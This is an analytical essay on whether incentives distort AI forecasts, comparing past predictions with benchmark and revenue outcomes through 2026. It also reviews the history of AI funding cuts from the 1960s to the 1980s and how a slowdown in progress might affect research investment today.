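| Academics | Grants and demand for their advice | Professional respectability and fear of another funding collapse |
| Safety organisations | Urgency attracts donors and staff | Fear that publicity will speed up development |
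| Critics with an audience | Warnings of imminent danger get attention | Predictions of a stall or crash also get attention |
| Researchers generally | Excitement about their own work | Fear of looking foolish |

People usually suspect founders of distorting the forecasts. A reader of *The case for AGI by 2030* objected to its use of company leaders' opinions, arguing that these leaders need investors and "it's their job to overhype". The reader compared them to tobacco executives talking about the safety of tobacco.

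Some anecdotal evidence suggests pressure in the other direction. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a participant recalls a private 2018 talk by people close to Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work. The speakers took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality because they thought saying so openly would influence what others did. If this was common, public forecasts from those years gave later dates than people really believed.

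A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten once assumed that people predicted AGI too soon because they hoped to live to see it. The reader later decided that social pressure had pushed Open Philanthropy's estimates the other way, but admitted that this idea was "worryingly difficult to properly falsify". Most claims about motives, including Taylor's, are also difficult to falsify.

Forecasting companies have interests too. ForecastBench compares AI systems' predictions with those of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. In the summer of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the AI systems were being compared with human scores from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells the services of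 superforecasters, so it has an obvious reason to object, but its point about the old scores is correct.

The objection does not make the earlier forecasts any more accurate, because they were about the same 2024 scores. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat those scores by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. The superforecasters gave the earliest date even though they had the most to lose. AI reached parity, which is slightly less than a win, well before all three dates.

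### What researchers expected in 2016

If forecasters were driven mainly by the incentive to excite people, the events they predict should tend to happen later than predicted. One of the best early records for testing this is a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, published as "When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?". They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. For each milestone below, the date is the year by which the typical respondent gave AI a 50% chance of success.

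| Milestone | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | Not met by then |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Met, at least for widely spoken languages |
| Write a high-school essay that earns a good grade | 2026 | Met about three years early |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Work as a retail salesperson | 2031 | Not yet due |
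| Write a bestselling book | 2049 | Not yet due |
| Work as a surgeon | 2053 | Not yet due |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | About 2060 | Met in 2026 |

Each date marks an even chance, so some of these forecasts should have come true early and some late even if the researchers had no bias. The pattern still doesn't look like hype, because the researchers were too optimistic about laundry, a physical task, but more than 30 years too pessimistic about mathematics. Language models had hardly begun in 2016, and Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, found that the models' progress in 2022 and 2023 still surprised most experts.

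The researchers remained cautious about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which collects regular forecasts, was less cautious and gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. OpenAI's models solved one, on the equations that describe fluid flow, in September 2026.

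### Forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a project that explains AI developments, asked its followers to forecast the following year, and Epoch AI analysed the answers from 421 people. Hype should be easy to find in this group, since half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

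The last column of the table divides the actual change by the change the median forecaster expected. A figure above 1 means the forecaster expected too little change.

| Measure | Start | Forecast | Result | Actual change ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
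| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.15 |

Some of the starting figures were already out of date. For example, OpenAI's o3 had scored 24% on FrontierMath, and the revenue figure relied on a number from August. Even with the revenue figure updated to $6.4 billion, the forecast would still have been too low. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19 billion, but it grew almost fivefold.

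The forecasters were therefore about right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. They greatly underestimated revenue, which people who believed the hype should have overestimated. But they overestimated how much the public would worry about technology, which fits a tendency for people absorbed in a subject to assume that everyone else soon will be too.

In explaining their Cybench estimates, many forecasters said they expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because strong hacking ability would bring unwelcome scrutiny. The companies reported them anyway, and Epoch AI thinks this helps explain why the forecast was 20 points too low. The forecasters' guess about incentives was plausible, but they gave it too much weight.

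### Forecasts for 2026

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) made the broadest comparison between groups in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Looking back over 18 months, he found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

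| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

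Todd was more optimistic than most on both benchmarks in the table. He gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. His revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may have been too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on national output or employment.

He explains his errors without mentioning incentives. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about low benchmark scores in percentage points instead of ratios, which made him expect too little progress on benchmarks where scores had just begun to rise.

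Todd has an interest in the answer, since he writes a newsletter about AGI and had argued that it could arrive by 2030. But his main examples are public scores, and he counts his own forecasts among the failures. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* also reports that participants underestimated progress on benchmarks, though not on other measures such as compute. The tournament paid them only for accuracy, so forecasters can evidently be too cautious even without a financial reason to be.

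The ranking of the groups partly fits Taylor's theory, because the people with the strongest reason to promise rapid progress promised the most. But company leaders also see unreleased models and know their companies' spending plans, which would put them at the same end of the ranking. Todd's scores can't separate the effect of incentives from that of inside knowledge. They do show that discounting what company leaders say, as is commonly advised, would have made forecasts worse in this period if it meant fully adopting the superforecasters' view.

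All these errors also have a common cause. Progress sped up in 2024 and stayed fast, so anyone who expected the older pace guessed too low on nearly every benchmark. A dozen missed forecasts from the same two years are therefore closer to one independent error than to twelve. If progress had slowed instead, the same forecasting habits could easily have made most forecasts too high.

### The loudest predictions

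Lists of famous predictions give the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by September 2026, and four of them had failed:

- Geoffrey Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in early 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.
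- Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The one success was a forecast that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor judged twelve predictions about 2025. Nine overestimated progress, including Amodei's and Musk's, and one was partly correct. Marcus correctly predicted that no system would complete more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of the year. Only Taylor herself had expected too little, because she doubted that language models would soon solve certain word puzzles.

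These lists are consistent with Todd's results, because both lists favour bold predictions. The Ledger deliberately collects the loudest, and Taylor notes that people who make striking near-term predictions are more likely to expect a lot from AI. Suppose 100 people predict the date of an advance, with answers spread evenly from two years too early to four years too late. On average they are a year too late. But the ten earliest predictions, which are the most likely to make headlines, are all at least 1.4 years too early.

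A prediction that misses its date may also come true shortly afterwards. One of the failed predictions on Taylor's list gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and an OpenAI model did so the following September. Todd suggests that when company leaders promised something within six months, it tended to take six to 18 months.

Progress has similarly lagged behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman within a few years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of its writers, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised this to about 75% in July. At 75%, a year of the scenario takes 16 months. Averaging the individual predictions gave a more flattering 75% in the original analysis, but they thought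 that method was less informative. The scenario underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Predictions that AI won't be able to do something can fail just as quickly. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores a list of predictions, including one made with 80% confidence that AI would still be worse than a typical ten-year-old at a game such as Pokémon by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after more than 100,000 steps, and in June Claude Fable 5 finished a later version in about 50 hours.

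A forecast's accuracy seems to depend at least as much on its subject as on who makes it. The forecasts that didn't come true on time mostly involved physical work, high reliability or changes in how people work, as with laundry, driverless cars and radiology. Hinton, an academic as well as a Google researcher, was as wrong about radiologists as carmakers were about driverless cars. Forecasters underestimated progress most in mathematics and programming contests, where software can check the answers.

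### Ranges that are too narrow

Forecasts can also be overconfident without being biased in either direction. The computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website to answer 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, most of them with a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. If people judge their uncertainty well, about nine in ten of these ranges should contain the answer.

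Before any of the answers were known, Carlini could tell that many readers' forecasts would be wrong. One question asked what share of human competitors the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Readers' ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no possible result fell inside more than half of them, so at least half of the readers had to be wrong, even though they could have given a range from 0 to 100%. Some put the upper limit below 50%, a level that Carlini thought OpenAI's o1 had probably already passed when he launched the survey.

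He found the same overconfidence across the questions, both among people who expected AGI to put everyone out of work and among those who thought language models would never be useful. His readers chose to take part and had little to gain from their answers, so the result is weak evidence about founders or professional critics, but it does show that people can be badly overconfident about AI without being paid for it. Wider ranges would help with this error, but moving every date later to correct for hype would help only the people whose dates were too early.

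### Dates for general AI

None of these scores tests Taylor's claim directly, because she was writing about AGI, and the ten-year forecast she attributes to executives runs until 2029. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* finds that most experts predict far less progress than company leaders who warn of imminent superintelligence, and that dispute is also unresolved. Incentives could distort these long-range forecasts more than short-range ones, such as a benchmark score for December, because a founder who predicts AGI in five years can raise several rounds of investment before anyone can check the prediction.

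Accuracy over one year may not imply accuracy in these longer forecasts either. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than people who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Todd's rule of thumb is also hard to apply to longer periods. If company leaders promise AGI in three years, it would arrive in three to four years if their dates typically slip by up to a year, but in three to nine if their predictions typically take up to three times as long to come true.

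The wording of a question can also change the answer by more than any plausible bias. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the typical answer was a 50% chance by 2061. They asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation, and the typical answer was a 50% chance by about 2138. The two conditions are nearly equivalent, since an occupation is made up of tasks.

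## What happened to research funding when AI disappointed before?

Exaggerated forecasts can do lasting damage if research funders believe them and then lose patience. Funders have cut AI research sharply several times since the 1960s. Most of the cuts hit one technique, one agency's programme or one country, and slower progress was seldom the only reason.

### The 1984 panel

A popular account, which goes back to Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI, describes an AI winter as a chain reaction in which researchers become pessimistic, the press follows, funders make severe cuts, and serious research ends. Crevier credited the idea to a panel at a 1984 AI conference that included Roger Schank of Yale. The panel's transcript, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), contains no such sequence, and the panellists disagreed about most of the links.

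Drew McDermott, also of Yale, opened with a worst case he thought unlikely. Within five years, the Pentagon's new AI programme would collapse "as autonomous vehicles fail to roll", Japan would abandon its own, every start-up would fail and large companies would lose interest. Researchers would then rename their projects because nobody would pay for AI.

Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant" and worried about big business instead. Companies such as Exxon and Xerox had set up AI groups, often staffed by people with little training in AI. He expected these groups to disappoint and the companies' presidents to complain to senior people at the Defense Department, which paid for much of the research in the field.

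John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University saw no clear reason why disappointed customers would stop funding research. He thought a customer whose program helped, but less than expected, would just be better informed. Ron Ohlander of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said government funding was hard to start but tended to continue once it had started.

If the popular account is right, bad publicity should come before the cuts. If Schank was right, complaints from business should.

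### Machine translation

From the mid-1950s the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA paid for research on translating Russian by computer. In 1964 they asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee, known as ALPAC, to advise them. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired it. Two of its members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned.

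The committee decided that most of this work had a practical aim and should be judged by whether it saved money, improved a service or met a need. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) found little need, noting that about 500 translators were looking for work through the government employment office in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. The Air Force's machine system took 109 days to deliver a document, largely because people had to correct the output, while documents sent to outside contractors took at least 65 days.

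The committee also calculated that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. Readers took about twice as long to read uncorrected machine output as a good human translation, and an agency pays for a translation once but for the extra reading time with every reader.

The committee also printed sentences from a 1954 demonstration beside recent machine output and observed that the old ones were easier to read. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, calls this comparison a major flaw. The 1954 program handled only a restricted set of sentences, whereas the later systems worked on ordinary, unprepared scientific text. The later task was much harder, so the worse output did not show that research had gone backwards.

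The National Academies' *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics* estimates that the government had spent some $20 million in ten years, more than a year's worth of government translation. Hutchins thinks American research on machine translation received closer to $12 million to $13 million. The larger figure includes $59,000 for the committee that wrote the report, $1.4 million for linguistics with little connection to translation, and military grants that partly paid for computer equipment.

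Pierce still recommended $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. That was more than the government had been spending annually on machine translation and everything related to it. The academy's reviewers had asked him for the figure because they feared that funders would read the report as a reason to end computational linguistics research too.

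The funders had started cutting well before the committee reported. In *Science*, Nelson (1967) wrote that they had been growing more pessimistic, and spending less, for four or five years. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964. Georgetown University's project, one of the best known, received no funding after 1963. The CIA had supplied about 94% of its $1.7 million, counting the grants in the National Academies' *Government Support of Machine-Translation Research* and the direct payments that Nelson reports.

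After the report, American government funding stayed very low for about 20 years, and Hutchins recalls that an interest in machine translation became "almost shameful". Work continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975, and the German company Siemens paid to revive the Texas project in 1978. Research also went on in Europe and Japan. Some of the sponsors and researchers had therefore lost faith before the cuts, and the bad reputation came after them. The press played no visible part in starting the cuts.

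### The Lighthill report

Britain's cuts began with the Science Research Council, which paid for most university science. It had helped establish a large AI department at the University of Edinburgh in the 1960s. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the council was worried by the early 1970s that British AI was not delivering the promised results, while Edinburgh's researchers were in conflict with one another. The council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician known for his work on fluids, to review the field.

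Lighthill divided AI into three parts. He saw value in automation for practical purposes and in using computers to study the brain. He had little faith in the work meant to connect the two, which included building general-purpose robots and was a speciality at Edinburgh.

His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program that has ten options at each step has 10 billion possible ten-step sequences to search. A computer ten times as fast can search only one step further, so better hardware helps very little unless the program can also ignore most of the options.

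The objection was sound, but Lighthill was not a neutral judge of the field's progress. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) found that the council had steered the apparently independent review from the start. Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. He spent 39 days on the review. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, John McCarthy pointed out that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with AI and cited no specific papers. Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, called him unqualified and too hasty.

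Some histories say that after the report appeared in 1973, the government ended support for AI at all but two universities, while others list three (Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex). Large-scale funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, a £350 million British computing effort started in response to Japan's plans. Edinburgh's AI research outlasted the cuts, and the University of Edinburgh's *History of AI at Edinburgh* divides it into four periods, only the first of which ends with the report. This case doesn't fit the chain reaction either, because the pessimism began with the funder, and leading AI researchers disputed it.

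### American defence money in the 1970s

During the 1960s, DARPA gave a few AI laboratories millions of dollars with few conditions. A 1969 law, the Mansfield Amendment, then required it to fund only research with a direct military purpose. The law applied to every subject, so basic AI research would have come under pressure even if the field had met all its targets.

The best-known cut was to speech recognition research. In 1971 DARPA began a five-year programme to build systems that could understand connected speech. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy came closest to the targets, largely because its designers had built in a lot of information about what a speaker might say. According to Crevier, DARPA felt that researchers had misled it and cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year.

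The roboticist Hans Moravec blamed funding cuts on researchers' own proposals. Researchers had promised DARPA more than they delivered, but felt that they couldn't promise less in the next proposal, so they promised more. He recalled officials wanting to teach some researchers a lesson by cutting contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing.

Ohlander gave the 1984 panel a milder explanation, saying that DARPA had dropped the speech programme in favour of newer ideas and kept most of its AI research intact. He had not been there at the time and was speaking for the agency, so his account needs some caution, but it fits other evidence that the damage was limited. The historian Thomas Haigh argues that there was no first AI winter. Membership of the main American society for AI researchers doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241, and reached 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership measures interest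 rather than money, and a field can attract people while its largest laboratories lose their grants, but serious research plainly did not end.

### The late 1980s

AI's next boom centered on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called R1 to configure orders for its computers, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The boom had several sources of funding, which did not all end for the same reason.

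| | Who paid | Sums | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | Companies | Over $1 billion a year by 1985, for AI generally | Many companies abandoned theirs by the early 1990s |
| Lisp machines | Companies and laboratories | A market of about $500 million | Sales collapsed in 1987, and most makers later failed |
| Fifth Generation project | Japan's trade ministry | $850 million | Ended in 1992 without meeting its main goals |
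| Strategic Computing Initiative | DARPA | $100 million by 1985 | DARPA cut its AI research sharply from 1987 |

Expert systems disappointed because they could not learn, failed badly on unusual cases, and had rules that were expensive to change. Lisp machines, computers designed to run the programming language most AI researchers used, failed because ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun had become fast enough to do the same job for less money. Customers who switched to these workstations might have been as enthusiastic about AI as before.

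The Fifth Generation project was meant to produce computers that could hold conversations, translate and reason. It fell far short, but the Japanese government kept funding it for about ten years. The American and British governments had also increased their spending on AI because they feared the project.

DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative. In 1984 Ohlander told the panel that the chances of another cut like the one to speech recognition were "nil". Three years later Jack Schwartz took charge of DARPA's computing office. He dismissed expert systems as clever programming, thought the agency should back whatever looked most promising, and cut AI "deeply and brutally", in the words of one history. The few projects that survived included a self-driving vehicle that never entered service and a planning system that the military used successfully in the 1991 Gulf War.

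Much of Drew McDermott's worst case had come true by 1992, including the failed vehicle, Japan's disappointment and the collapse of many start-ups. Funding for AI did not disappear, but the name became a handicap for about 15 years. Researchers called their work machine learning, informatics or knowledge-based systems, partly to avoid the stigma when they applied for grants. In 1984, an audience member had already told the panel that his company was trying to drop the term "AI".

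Funding for neural networks rose and fell at different times from funding for the rest of AI. It dwindled after a 1969 book criticized the approach, and recovered in the mid-1980s, shortly before expert systems declined. The research that led to AlexNet therefore survived a long period with little money.

### How widespread was the hype?

People often argue that current forecasts are doubtful because earlier AI researchers promised human-level machines, failed to deliver them and lost their funding. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) tested part of this story for Open Philanthropy by reading histories of the field and checking the original sources of famous predictions. He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people commonly exaggerate how strong it was.

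In 1960, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, though in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as face-to-face services and some manual work. A 1970 article in *Life* quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying this, and the article contained a careless error, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

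There was optimism too. The statistician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosive development in science in 1978. But in a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected adult human-level machines within 20 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50. When Lighthill wrote his report that year, most people working in or near the field already expected a long wait.

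The 1980s boom had even less to do with human-level AI, since companies were buying expert systems for narrow tasks. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser used includes only three predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, all of which extrapolated trends in computing power. The collection is small and draws heavily on a few groups of people, so it could have missed others. It also leaves out private grant proposals, which probably contained the promises that mattered most to funders.

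Given Muehlhauser's findings, failed predictions of human-level AI probably didn't cause the cuts. Unmet narrower promises, such as usable translations of Russian or speech recognition for military pilots, are a better explanation. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, said in 1982 that the field had become locked into "ever-increasing exaggeration" when funding was hard to get. Moravec described much the same thing. If they were right, scarce funding contributed to the exaggeration that later angered funders.

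### Broken promises and a few funders

Funders asked whether the research was useful yet, and compared it with what researchers had promised or with what else the money could buy. None of them seems to have measured the pace of progress and reacted when it fell. A project could therefore lose its funding while improving, if it had started from a very low level. Japan's project kept its funding despite missing its goals, because the ministry had committed itself to a long programme.

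The cuts were deep because few people controlled the money. Three agencies paid for American machine translation, one council paid for most British AI, and one new office director at DARPA could undo much of his predecessors' programme. Researchers whose only sponsor lost interest had few other places to apply. Some work resumed where there was a second funder, such as Siemens in Texas.

Having many funders protects a field only if they don't all have the same reason to leave. Hundreds of companies invested in AI in the 1980s, but a cheaper kind of computer hurt every maker of Lisp machines at once. Schank was right that companies would be disappointed with many of their AI groups, but there is little evidence that their complaints reached DARPA in the way he feared.

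### The mood of 2018 to 2020

By the end of 2019, many researchers again sensed a plateau. That Christmas, Eric Jang, a robotics researcher at Google, reread the 1984 transcript and posted extracts on his blog as *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"* (Jang, 2019). He wrote that much of the transcript could have been written 35 years later to describe what many AI researchers were feeling.

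The first step in the supposed chain had therefore happened, and the press was also asking about an AI winter, but investors kept spending. Stanford's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics about the field, reported that private investment in AI grew by 5.7% in 2019 and by 9.3% in 2020, despite the pandemic. In 2021 it more than doubled, to about $93.5 billion.

The number of new companies that received funding for the first time fell from 1,051 in 2019 to 762 in 2020 and 746 in 2021. Piekniewski had forecast in 2018 that new companies would be the first to lose funding in an AI winter, and this part of his forecast was correct. But the money stayed in the field and went to fewer, larger companies.

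### The fall in 2022

Private AI investment fell in 2022 for the first time in a decade, down 26.7% to $91.9 billion, according to the 2023 edition of the AI Index. This implies a 2021 total of about $125 billion, a third more than the previous edition had reported, so totals from different editions are not comparable. Investment in 2022 was still 18 times as high as in 2013.

The rapid rise in interest rates in 2022 explains the drop better than disappointment with AI does. Higher rates made distant profits less valuable, and technology companies' share prices fell. Venture funding for start-ups of all kinds dropped by about 35%, according to the data company Crunchbase, and funding for AI fell slightly less than the rest.

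Total private investment in AI fell by another 7% in 2023, according to the AI Index, but investment in generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) rose almost eightfold to $25.2 billion. Investors were responding to the success of ChatGPT. The surge largely coincided with a lull in progress, during GPT-4's long lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Unlike the sponsors of machine translation, these investors could see that existing models already had a large market.

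Funding for AI can shrink for reasons unrelated to AI, as it did in 2022. Economists have studied how such periods affect research.

### What happens to research in a downturn

Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies, mostly in stages, and hope that a few large successes will pay for many failures. In *Financial Distancing* (2020), Howell, Lerner and colleagues found that early-stage investment fell by 38% in the two months after COVID-19 reached the United States, while later-stage investment changed little. The same pattern appeared in recessions between 1976 and 2017.

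They also found that venture-backed companies' patents from recessions received fewer citations from later patents, were less original and had weaker links to fundamental science. The effect was stronger for companies backed by funds that specialise in early-stage investment. Citations are an imperfect measure of an invention's value, but all three measures were lower for patents from recessions.

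Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation*, studied the opposite situation. Start-ups first funded in a hot market, when investors were backing many companies, were more likely to go bankrupt than those first funded in quieter years. But those that went public were worth more on the day they did so, and had more patents and citations. If investors had merely become careless, the companies that went public should not have been better. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf concluded that abundant money leads investors to try riskier and more original ideas.

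One reason is that the first investor depends on later ones. Suppose an experiment costs $1 million and has a one in five chance of working. If it works, another $10 million will turn it into a company worth $20 million, a gain of $10 million. When later funding is certain, the expected profit is

0.2 × $10 million − $1 million = $1 million

In a slump there may be only a 40% chance that anyone will provide the $10 million. The calculation becomes

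0.2 × 0.4 × $10 million − $1 million = −$0.2 million

The first investor now refuses, although the technology hasn't changed. An experiment with an 80% chance of working would still be worth funding, with an expected profit of $2.2 million. So when later funding is scarce, the experiments least likely to work lose their funding first, which fits what Howell and colleagues found in the patents.

These are averages across many industries, and most of the companies had nothing to do with AI. Recessions also reduce sales and hiring, so the patents don't isolate the effect of scarce funding. But the pattern matters here because progress in deep learning has recovered from slowdowns when a new method became available, and new methods are usually risky bets at first. A funding slump that began during a lull could delay the advance that would have ended it, making the lull harder to tell from a plateau.

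## What would slowing progress do to research investment now?

In the 1960s and 1970s a few agencies could end most of the research on an AI technique by declining to renew their grants. Today the companies that do the most expensive research also sell its results. A slowdown would therefore affect research budgets mainly through customers and investors, and it could worsen, because cuts to research slow progress further.

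### Progress, revenue and capital

A more capable model attracts customers and raises the revenue that investors expect from the next one. Investors and lenders then provide more capital, and the company spends it on compute and staff, which produce further progress. The reverse can also happen. If a new model disappoints, investors expect less revenue and provide less money, research grows more slowly, and the next model is more likely to disappoint too.

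Investors act on expected revenue, so budgets can change before any customer leaves. Budgets can also keep growing for a while after progress has slowed, because companies order chips and sign contracts for data centres years ahead.

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, which converts recent revenue into a yearly figure, tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. It then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. Revenue, spending and capabilities have so far risen together, which fits the loop but can't show how strongly each part drives the next.

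### Who pays for the research

The most detailed public accounts come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with American regulators on 26 October before a planned stock market listing. The table combines figures from the filing with Epoch AI's estimates of compute spending.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute cost per dollar of revenue |
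|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $433 million | $10.56 |
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | $2.01 |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $8.95 billion | $0.55 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | About $17 billion | Nearly $10 billion | About $0.60 |

The half-year figures are from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The compute figures for 2023 and the third quarter are from *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, who puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year.

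In 2023 investors paid for nearly all of Anthropic's compute. By 2026 revenue from customers more than covered the compute bill, most of which went to research. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that serving customers took less than a third of the compute bill for the first half of the year, or under $3 billion. Revenue was more than five times the cost of serving customers, although Anthropic also has to pay its 5,300 employees and cover other costs.

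Anthropic's headline loss is misleading. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion loss in the first half was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that convert into Anthropic shares had become more valuable. The operating loss was $693 million, and operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash.

*Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) attributes a third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion largely to computing costs. But revenue exceeded those costs by about $7 billion, so most of the loss must have come from something else, probably another charge of the same kind.

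Anthropic also still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised from investors, according to Mowshowitz's calculation in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Google and Meta can instead pay for research out of advertising profits. Most start-ups depend on investors, and universities depend on grants and whatever compute they can rent or borrow.

The main risk is what Anthropic has promised to spend. Totals vary with the date and the method of counting, from more than $500 billion to about $800 billion in October. In an amended filing on 2 November, Anthropic reported more than $895 billion, with about $448 billion due before the end of 2030. Many of the contracts cannot be cancelled, or require payment even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity, whereas most customers pay only for what they use and could leave quickly.

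The sources of money also overlap. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, supply its computers, sell its models through their cloud services and compete with it. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss*, reports that the two companies have invested or promised up to $73 billion, while Anthropic has committed to spend about $225 billion with them. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and its five largest customers provide about a quarter. If Amazon or Google lost confidence in AI, Anthropic could lose an investor and a sales channel at once.

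### Compute growth at a quarter of its old rate

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how METR's time horizon would change if companies added compute more slowly. Its results imply that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year. If training compute grew about 4.4-fold a year, algorithms supplied roughly 46% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale, and compute supplied the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses this 46% share, with a range of 31% to 71%.

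As an illustration, suppose the horizon doubles every 131 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2023, and compute growth then falls to a quarter of its rate. If algorithms keep improving as before, the new doubling time is

131 / (0.46 + 0.54 × 0.25) ≈ 220 days

If algorithmic progress also falls to a quarter of its old rate, the doubling time is

131 / 0.25 = 524 days

Progress slows by about 40% in the first case and by 75% in the second. Using Tadepalli's range for the algorithms' share puts the first result between 167 and 272 days but doesn't change the second.

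Whitfill and colleagues' theory favours the longer figure. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so slower growth in compute eventually slows algorithmic progress too. In the model,

growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute

where λ measures how strongly research output responds to compute, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If compute for training and experiments both grow half as fast, the horizon grows half as fast as well. The adjustment takes some months, so a slowdown might at first look like the 220-day case and then drift towards 524.

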